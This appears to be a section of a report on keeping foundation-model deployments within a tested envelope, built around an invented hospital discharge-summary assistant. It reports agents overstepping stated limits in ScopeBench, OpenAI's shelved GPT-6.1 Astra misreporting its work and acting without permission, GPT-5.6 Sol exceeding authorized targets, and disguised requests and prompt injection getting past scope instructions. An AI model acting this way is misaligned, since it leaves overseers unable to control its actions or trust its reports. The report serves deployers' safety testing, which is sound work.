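The policy covers what Anthropic permits a hospital to do, not whether the model will work for that purpose. Anthropic warns that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases". The policy also changes. In 2025 its high-risk requirements applied only to outputs that reached consumers, but they now also cover decisions a business makes about people, such as whom to hire. A deployer should record which version it relied on.

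Even the name of the model can be ambiguous. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that some of the queries were harmless. A hospital testing Fable 5 would have needed to know whether Opus 4.8 had written any of the drafts, and whether this was more likely for some diagnoses than others.

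New versions also arrive quickly. Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after the card for Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* warns customers that the model behaves differently from earlier ones in a few ways. It gives advice on instructions written for older models and on what to do if the model stops before finishing a task. A model that stops early while writing a discharge summary could leave out the medication list.

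A newer version of a model isn't necessarily better at everything. Mythos 5.1 had mixed results compared with Mythos 5 on Anthropic's standard safety tests.

### An invented specification for discharge summaries

The hospital in this example, its assistant and all its figures are invented. Before adopting the assistant, the hospital ran a trial on 320 discharges. Each patient's treating doctor edited the assistant's draft discharge letter, while a colleague wrote the real letter in the usual way. Two pharmacists then compared each edited draft with the patient's full record.

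The pharmacists counted a serious error whenever a medicine, dose, allergy or follow-up test was wrong or missing. The hospital had decided beforehand to accept a rate of up to 3%, about the same as in its doctors' own letters.

Twenty of the patients were on dialysis. Among the other 300, two edited drafts contained a serious error.

| Item | Specification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Draft a summary of one hospital stay for a doctor to edit and sign | 2 serious errors in 300 edited drafts |
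| Users | Doctors who treated the patient | 25 such doctors took part in the trial |
| Patients | Adults on general medical wards, except dialysis patients | All 300 patients fitted this description |
| Languages | English records and English summaries | All 300 cases were in English |
| Input sources | Typed notes, laboratory results and the medication chart | The trial used only these; in a separate test, the assistant missed instructions in 6 of 30 scanned notes |
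| Tools and permissions | Can read one patient's record and save a draft; can't send letters or change prescriptions | The record system blocked all 100 attempts to exceed these permissions |
| Model version | One fixed version, with the instructions, settings and safeguards from the trial | The same combination produced every draft |
| Excluded uses | Children, maternity patients, new diagnoses, dose advice and questions from patients | None, which is why the hospital excludes them |
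| Exit triggers | A new model version or new instructions; a scanned note or missing medication chart; more than 3 serious errors in a monthly check of 100 summaries | The software withheld a draft for all 40 test records with a scanned note or missing chart |
| Fallback | The doctor writes the summary without the assistant | On a trial day without it, every ward finished its summaries by evening |

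Two errors in 300 is a rate of 0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 2.4%, which is entirely below the hospital's limit of 3%. But if the hospital discharges 40 such patients a day, that rate still means about two serious errors a week. The hospital accepts that risk because its doctors' own letters seem no safer.

The pharmacists found no serious errors in the 20 drafts for dialysis patients, but with so few cases the true rate could be as high as 17%. An error could also do more harm in these patients, because kidney failure changes the safe dose of many drugs. The hospital therefore leaves them out until it has tested more drafts for them.

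The table lists conditions one at a time, and some could cause problems in combination. A tired doctor editing the summary of a very long stay meets every condition in the table, but the trial may have included few such cases. The hospital could test more of them or restrict the assistant to shorter stays.

Almost everything in this specification comes from the hospital. If the hospital bought the assistant from another company, as Nabla's customers do, that company would also have to supply the instructions and settings and announce any changes. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) distinguishes four parties that may hold part of the information: the provider of the foundation model, a company that fine-tunes it, a company that builds it into a product, and the deployer.

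### Intended purpose in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides some of these responsibilities by law. A "provider" is roughly a developer, but the term also covers a company that has someone else develop a system and then sells it under its own name. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online text, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions. Instructions, sales materials and technical documentation count as evidence of that intention.

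"Reasonably foreseeable misuse" means use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behavior or from interaction with other systems. In the invented hospital, a rushed doctor might ask the assistant to suggest a dose, which the hospital didn't intend but could easily have predicted.

An intended purpose, like a medical device's declared use, can be wider than the operating envelope. It still matters legally because it helps determine whether a system is "high-risk" and must meet the Act's stricter requirements. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as hiring or assessing credit, or because it is a product that needs an independent assessment, such as some medical devices, or a safety component of one.

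*Article 25*, in the European Commission's text, gives a deployer a provider's duties if it changes the purpose of a system already on the market or in service, and the new purpose makes the system high-risk when it wasn't before. For example, a company might take a general chat assistant that doesn't count as high-risk and use it to rank job applicants. It would then have a provider's duties, even if it hadn't changed the model.

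The discharge assistant is harder to classify. If it only restates the record, it might not be high-risk, but adding dose advice could make it a medical device that needs an independent assessment. Having a doctor sign every letter wouldn't change the classification, because human involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Arthur Cox points out.

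Lawyers also disagree about who decides the intended purpose of a general system. DLA Piper (2026) argues that the user does, because the user chooses the specific use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) puts more of the burden on the provider. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the draft treats those uses as intended.

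On that reading, the chat assistant would already have been high-risk when the company began ranking applicants with it. The company wouldn't have made it high-risk, so the provider would seem to keep its duties. But the guidelines are a nonbinding draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The draft leaves some cases unclear. CEE Legal Matters raises the possibility of OpenAI forbidding customers to screen CVs with ChatGPT but exempting a few valuable clients. That could make all of ChatGPT high-risk, or only those clients' use of it.

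A separate test applies to a company that changes the model itself. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the company may become the provider of a new general-purpose model if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A hospital that retrained a leading model on its own letters would use far less than that, but it could still become the provider of a high-risk system by changing the model's purpose.

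None of these high-risk duties apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for uses such as employment and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the latest update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. Until the new dates arrive, a deployer that wants a list of a model's known limitations may have to negotiate for it.

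### Do language tasks have boundaries?

A reasonable objection to this approach is that language tasks have no clear boundaries. A car's computer can check whether the car is traveling faster than 60 km/h, but no instrument can measure when a model has gone from summarizing to advising. "The patient should continue warfarin" might be a restatement of a doctor's decision or a new one, depending on what the record contains. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern.

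Software can check much of an envelope without interpreting the meaning of the text, though, including the patient's age, the ward, the language of the record, the presence of scanned notes and the model version. The hospital can also replace the chat box with a single button that drafts a summary, which makes it much harder for doctors to ask for a dose. This removes some of the flexibility that made a general model attractive, but a hospital that wants only summaries loses little.

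Whether a sentence restates the record or gives advice still depends on its meaning. The hospital could require every recommendation in a draft to link to an entry in the record, so that a doctor could quickly check whether somebody had made that decision. Some sentences would remain debatable. Engineers working on automated driving face a similar problem when they decide how much rain counts as heavy, and they usually set a cautious limit.

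The objection is much stronger against an open-ended assistant that hundreds of employees use for whatever they like, because nobody could specify and test every task. The deployer could write specifications for the few uses where an error would do serious harm and tell employees that the others are untested, but it would have to rely on employees to recognize the difference.

### Do disclaimers reduce risk?

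Developers could also use a written envelope to shift blame. OpenAI recommended against using Whisper in high-risk domains, but thousands of clinicians still used a tool built on it. A developer can exclude every dangerous use in its terms, sell the model to hospitals anyway and point to the terms after an accident.

The AI Act may even encourage this. When a deployer becomes a provider by changing a system's purpose, the original provider normally has to share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. But the European Commission's text waives this duty if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The new provider must then fulfill all the duties of a provider without a right under that rule to the information it needs to do so.

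The Act separately requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with its suppliers about information and technical access, but a developer that has ruled out the use has little reason to sign one.

The European Commission's draft guidelines offer some protection, because a provider can't avoid high-risk status by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples or marketing promote that use. For example, an exclusion wouldn't be enough for a company that advertised its assistant to emergency departments. Competition might also help. Victoria Hordern, a lawyer quoted by CEE Legal Matters, expects that providers might start to advertise which uses they allow, and a hospital could then favor a developer that supports medical use.

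An exclusion reduces risk only if it changes what somebody does. A hospital that reads "We have not tested this on children" knows what to test or avoid, but it can't act on "Not suitable for all use cases", which is true of every product. Software that blocks access to children's records prevents its use on children altogether.

Developers can enforce some exclusions themselves. Anthropic monitors for violations of its policy and can suspend customers, as OpenAI suspended FoloToy. But a developer can detect a request for explicit content much more easily than a hospital's use of an assistant on an untested ward. The hospital has to enforce that limit, and can test it by trying to draft a summary for an invented patient on that ward.

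## How could a foundation-model deployment be monitored and kept within its envelope?

The hypothetical hospital's specification lists which patients and records the discharge-summary assistant may handle. The hospital also needs checks that enforce those limits and catch errors the assistant makes within them. Suppose a doctor uses the assistant to draft a summary for a 71-year-old woman whose team stopped her blood thinner on her third day in hospital. If the summary lists the drug as current, she could have a serious bleed.

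### From request to signed summary

Before the model runs, software checks that the patient is an adult on a general medical ward, isn't on dialysis, and has a medication chart and no scanned notes. It reads these details from fields in the record, so it will miss a patient who started dialysis yesterday if nobody has updated the field. It also can't detect an instruction that a doctor gave by phone and never wrote down.

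The record system then gives the assistant access to this one patient's record and permission to save a draft. These limits hold even if the model misbehaves, because the record system enforces them. If a letter from an outside clinic contains a prompt injection, the model still can't email the record to anyone. But it could write something false in the draft, because it has permission to write drafts.

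Next, software checks that every drug in the draft matches a current entry in the medication chart, and that every current entry appears in the draft. This would catch the blood thinner if the chart lists it as stopped. If the team recorded the decision to stop it only in a typed note, the draft could match the chart and both would be wrong.

Human review can use knowledge that is missing from the record. For example, the doctor who edits the draft may remember stopping a drug that the record still lists, but a colleague who took over that morning wouldn't know. Doctors may also read less carefully after months of good drafts, so a short trial could overestimate how many errors they catch.

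Treating these checks as independent can make the estimated error rate too low. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a serious error, the software catches 60% of those, and doctors catch 80% of the rest. Then 0.4% of signed summaries would contain a serious error. But the errors that the software misses are probably the more plausible ones. If doctors catch only half of them, the rate rises to 1%.

Each month, pharmacists compare 100 signed summaries with the full records, and more than three serious errors would trigger the fallback. This sampling can reveal errors that got past every earlier check, but it happens after the letters have gone out and isn't very sensitive. If the true error rate rose from 0.7% to 3%, a month's sample would have only about a 35% chance of triggering the fallback, compared with about 86% if the rate rose to 6%. The pharmacists also can't detect mistakes in the record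 itself, so the hospital could ask family doctors which summaries turned out to be wrong.

The fallback, in which the doctor writes the summary without the assistant, works only if doctors have time for it. The Thai eye clinics' system rejected one photograph in five. If the input check rejected patients at that rate, the wards might fall behind.

### How well do models refuse requests outside their job?

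The hospital's single button prevents most off-topic requests. Many companies instead deploy chat assistants that accept any text, and rely partly on the model to refuse requests outside its job.

*OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well instructions keep a model to a narrow job. The researchers gave each model 21 jobs in turn, such as helping bank customers or scheduling medical appointments. The instructions for each job listed what the assistant should do and what it must refuse, with examples. Each assistant received 50 requests that fit its job and 3,351 factual exam questions unrelated to it. The researchers also used another model to disguise each exam question as a request related to the job.

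The table shows English results for the larger model tested from each of six open-weight families, whose models anyone can download, followed by three leading closed models of the time.

| Model | Proper requests accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 99% | 80% | 36% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
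| Phi-4 (15B) | 95% | 84% | 28% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 98% | 63% |

Mistral refused more disguised off-topic questions than any other open model in the table, but it also refused more than a quarter of proper requests. The closed models did much better overall, although the smaller ones could do poorly. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, refused only 8% of undisguised off-topic questions.

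Lei and colleagues tested seven sizes of Qwen-3 with and without letting the model reason before it answered. Their overall score combined accepting proper requests and refusing the rest. Reasoning lowered the score for five sizes, often drastically, and raised it by more than 20 points for the other two.

Answering one off-topic question could also make a model more likely to answer others. After Llama-3.3, acting as a human-resources assistant, answered one disguised off-topic question, its refusal rate for undisguised ones fell from almost 100% to 53%. A deployer can limit this by starting a new conversation for each task.

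A simple change to the prompt often helped models refuse disguised questions. Lei and colleagues added a line after each request telling the model to return to its original instructions before responding. Llama-3.3 then refused 85% of disguised questions, up from 4%, and still accepted 98% of proper requests. But the same line cut Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's acceptance of proper requests from 97% to 57%, and Mistral's in Hindi from 67% to 19%. Another version, which asked the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding, raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised questions from 63% to 75% and barely reduced its acceptance of proper requests.

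A deployer who copies one of these lines therefore needs to test it on the same model, in every language its users speak, and with both proper and improper requests.

These results don't show how often ordinary users would get an off-topic answer, because few would disguise an exam question. The test also leaves out the cases that matter most to a hospital. A physics question is obviously outside the job of a discharge assistant, but a question about the dose of a drug on the patient's chart is much closer to it. Lei and colleagues consider a high score necessary but not sufficient. They used a further disguise to get leading closed models to answer a coding request outside the assistant's job.

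### A million requests, 24,400 flags

A company can also run a separate classifier that flags out-of-scope requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that classifiers and user monitoring may be useful both to the model's developer and to companies that configure their own deployments. But out-of-scope requests may be rare, and then even an accurate classifier can flag more in-scope requests than out-of-scope ones.

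Suppose that 0.5% of a million requests are out of scope. A classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
| In scope | 19,900 | 975,100 | 995,000 |
| Total | 24,400 | 975,600 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4,500 of the 24,400 flags, or about 18%, are correct. Reviewing all 24,400 at two minutes each would take one person about 20 working weeks. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in four cases out of five may also start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

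Catching more of the out-of-scope requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct. If the classifier caught all 5,000, that share would be 20%. If it caught no more than it does now but wrongly flagged 0.2% of proper requests instead of 2%, the share would rise to 69%.

A second classifier could screen the flags before a person sees them. If it kept 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the false ones, 6,040 would remain and 67% of them would be correct. Together, the two classifiers would miss 950 out-of-scope requests, compared with 500 for the first alone. The calculation assumes that the second classifier is as accurate on requests the first misclassified as it is on others, which is unlikely if both use the same underlying model.

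A random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would have only about a 40% chance of containing even one of the original classifier's 500 misses.

If the classifier is itself a foundation model, it needs its own tests. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models on recognizing 232 features of road scenes, such as signs, markings and weather, that could help determine whether a self-driving car was inside its design domain. The number of features a model recognized depended on how the prompt was written. A change to a monitor's prompt or model version could therefore change how many problems it finds, even if users behave as before.

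### Changes in use

People may find new uses for a chat assistant after the company has tested it. To notice this, the company can sample requests at random each month, sort them by topic and compare the mix of topics with the mix in its trial. The drift statistics described earlier can help show whether a change is larger than chance would explain.

Checking the topics of a sample of requests works best for detecting changes that affect many requests. If none of 500 sampled requests asks for a dose, the true share of such requests could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million. The company should search separately for rare topics that could lead to serious harm, for example by looking for drug names next to words about dosing.

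The hospital's button always sends the same request, so sampling topics would reveal little. The hospital could instead track the patients' wards, ages and lengths of stay. If the share of very long stays grew, that would be a reason to test more of those cases.

### Changes in the model

The developer may change the model even if its use stays the same, and the model's name may not reveal the change. OpenAI says advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) presents safety tests for an October update to two models that kept their names.

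A deployer can *pin* the version, which means setting its software to use a particular release of the model rather than the newest one. This gives the deployer time to test an update, but it works only until the developer eventually retires the old release, and a pinned model may miss safety improvements. Even if the version is pinned, the developer might change safeguards outside the model, such as the rules that sent some of Claude Fable 5's queries to another model.

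Before updating, the hospital can run a *regression test*, which reruns a fixed set of cases to check that the new version hasn't broken anything that used to work. It could give the old and new versions the same 200 patient records and have pharmacists examine every case where the old draft was right and the new one was wrong.

Ordinary records alone would make a weak test. At the trial's error rate of 0.7%, the old version would make one or two serious errors in 200 drafts. A version with twice that error rate would make about three, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The hospital should therefore include many difficult records, such as those in which a doctor stopped a drug or changed its dose on the last day.

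Staff should also run each record through the assistant several times, because the model can write different drafts from the same information. A fault that appears in 10% of drafts has a 90% chance of being missed in one run, but only a 35% chance of being missed in ten. If staff repeatedly adjust the instructions until a fixed set of test cases passes, the score may improve more than the assistant does, so they should hold some cases back for a final check.

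OpenAI uses regression tests to check that new models still resist attacks that worked on earlier ones. It also compared GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding tool. Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. A hospital could do something similar by running last month's discharges through a new model, which would include combinations of problems that nobody had thought to put in the fixed test.

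The software around the model needs retesting too. TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a page in a software directory, cites OpenAI's changelog as saying that one of OpenAI's interfaces now handles the field for top-level instructions differently. A hospital that had put the assistant's limits in that field would need to check that they still worked, however good the new model was.

If the new version passes, the hospital could run it in a silent trial, with doctors still using drafts from the old version, and then introduce it on one ward. The hospital should keep the old version available until the new one has been through at least one monthly check.

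### When the provider can't be inspected

A hospital can test the assistant's drafts, but it usually can't inspect how the developer trained the model or how well the developer's controls work. *Operational Assurance for LLM-Based Systems under Governance Opacity* (Pinacho-Davidson, 2026) proposes that deployers concentrate on the application, where they can observe what happens. The approach borrows from "zero trust" in cybersecurity, which assumes no component is trustworthy and verifies every interaction.

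The deployer would start with black-box tests, which need no knowledge of the model's internals. Automated tools would try to provoke harmful answers with increasingly manipulative prompts. Pinacho-Davidson proposes rating each problem by how much harm it could do and how hard it is to provoke. A dangerous answer to an ordinary question would count as more severe than the same answer after an elaborate attack, because users could encounter it by accident.

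Grey-box tests would then draw on what the deployer knows about its own users, rules and data. In the invented hospital, for example, making up a plausible drug name might be a moderate problem in general but a critical one in a discharge summary. The tests would also check whether the system had retrieved the right documents and whether its answer agreed with them.

The system would produce a digitally signed record of every relevant interaction, covering the context, the sources it retrieved, the components involved and any critical events. The deployer would keep monitoring after updates to the model, its instructions or its data.

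The signed record would help investigators after an accident. If the woman's summary wrongly listed her blood thinner, they could check whether the assistant had received the note about stopping it. If it had, the error occurred in drafting the summary. If it hadn't, the hospital would need to fix the software that selects the notes. But a signature can show only that nobody has altered the record since the system signed it, not that the record was complete or why the model failed to use a note.

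Pinacho-Davidson's paper proposes a framework but reports no trial of it, so its cost and effectiveness are unknown. A small clinic might struggle to run these tests after every update. The approach can't replace information from the developer, since a deployer's tests could easily miss a rare fault that the developer already knows about. Pinacho-Davidson presents it as a practical measure for current conditions, not a substitute for stronger oversight of developers.

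### Limits on what agents can do

An agent uses tools to carry out a task over several steps, so it can do harm before anyone reads its output. If the discharge assistant could also change prescriptions, a doctor might review the letter too late to prevent harm.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services. It defines each level of autonomy by which tools an agent may use to read information, which it may use to change things, and which checks it can't bypass. For example, if a service slows down after a software update, an agent might be allowed to search the logs and propose undoing the update. Before the update was undone everywhere, separate software would check the plan against company policy and try it on a small part of the system, reversing the change if the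 problem got worse.

Bilal and colleagues found fairly strong evidence for agents that read information and diagnose problems, but much less for agents that make changes. This suggests expanding an agent's permissions in steps, each supported by its own evidence.

Telling an agent to stay within its limits is a poor substitute for restricting its permissions. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 30 security-testing tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a stated limit. In one task, the agent had to look for a code in a restricted helpdesk ticket without changing who owned any ticket. It could get the code only by using an internal function that reassigned the ticket to its own account, so respecting the limit meant stopping without the code.

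The agents broke the limits in 558 of 1,440 runs, or 39%. Claude Opus 4.8 stayed within them in 70% of its runs, compared with 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though Opus was better at completing the tasks when there were no limits. Trinity Large Thinking had the highest rate, 87%, but it could complete only 12% of the tasks even without limits, so inability may partly explain its result.

Rewriting the limits as a formal list of rules made no consistent difference. In the helpdesk example, removing the account's access to the reassignment function would have blocked reassignment regardless of what the agent understood or intended.

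These rates are higher than a deployer should expect in ordinary work, because every task forced the agent to choose between failing and breaking a rule. They also depend partly on an AI judge, which reviewed the runs that ended without a correct answer and found 331 of the 558 violations. A human expert checked the judge and found that it missed no violations but wrongly flagged about 9.5% of runs without violations. Correcting for this would put Opus's figure at 77% and Sonnet's at 38%.

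The judge would be much less useful for monitoring ordinary work. About 72% of its flags in ScopeBench were correct because violations were common. If its error rates stayed the same but only 0.5% of a million runs contained violations, it would raise almost 100,000 flags, of which about 5% would be correct. Having the judge review all million runs would cost about $230,000, at the $0.23 average per run in its calibration test.

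People don't always agree on what counts as a violation either. Five people reviewed 100 of these runs and all agreed on only 68, so a deployer should write down borderline examples as well as general rules.

### The model OpenAI shelved

Developers also test whether agents stay within their authorized tasks. OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in its products, while GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, never did.

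Later that month, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

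If an agent exceeds its task and also misreports what it did, a user who relies on its report may never find out. A deployer should therefore take the record of an agent's actions from the tools it used rather than from its report.

The case is good evidence for retesting every version, because GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on one test could not show how its successor would behave, even though the successor was more capable. Internal tests revealed the problems, so the case doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra harmed customers. OpenAI had separately disclosed that its agents accessed US and Australian government websites in unintended ways, but IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports don't establish a link between those incidents and this model.

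OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A hospital would still need to test it on its own discharges.

### Privacy and needless refusals

Monitoring can harm users by exposing private information. In the example of a million requests, reviewers would read 19,900 proper ones, which in a hospital could contain diagnoses or family problems. A deployer can reduce this harm by running the classifier on its own computers and keeping only the topic and result for most requests, but it would then have less evidence if something went wrong.

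One compromise is to keep full records for flagged requests and a small random sample, let only a few trained reviewers see them, and delete them after a fixed period. That period should be long enough for people to notice errors. A family doctor might not discover a mistake in a discharge summary until the patient's next appointment, several weeks later.

If the classifier blocked requests automatically, it would save reviewers' time but refuse 19,900 proper requests to stop 4,500 improper ones. Blocking is worthwhile only if answering an improper request does, on average, more than about 4.4 times as much harm as refusing a proper one. A bank probably shouldn't refuse thousands of customers to stop its assistant from writing poems. A hospital might accept that many refusals to prevent dangerous dose advice, especially if a refused user could immediately reach a pharmacist.
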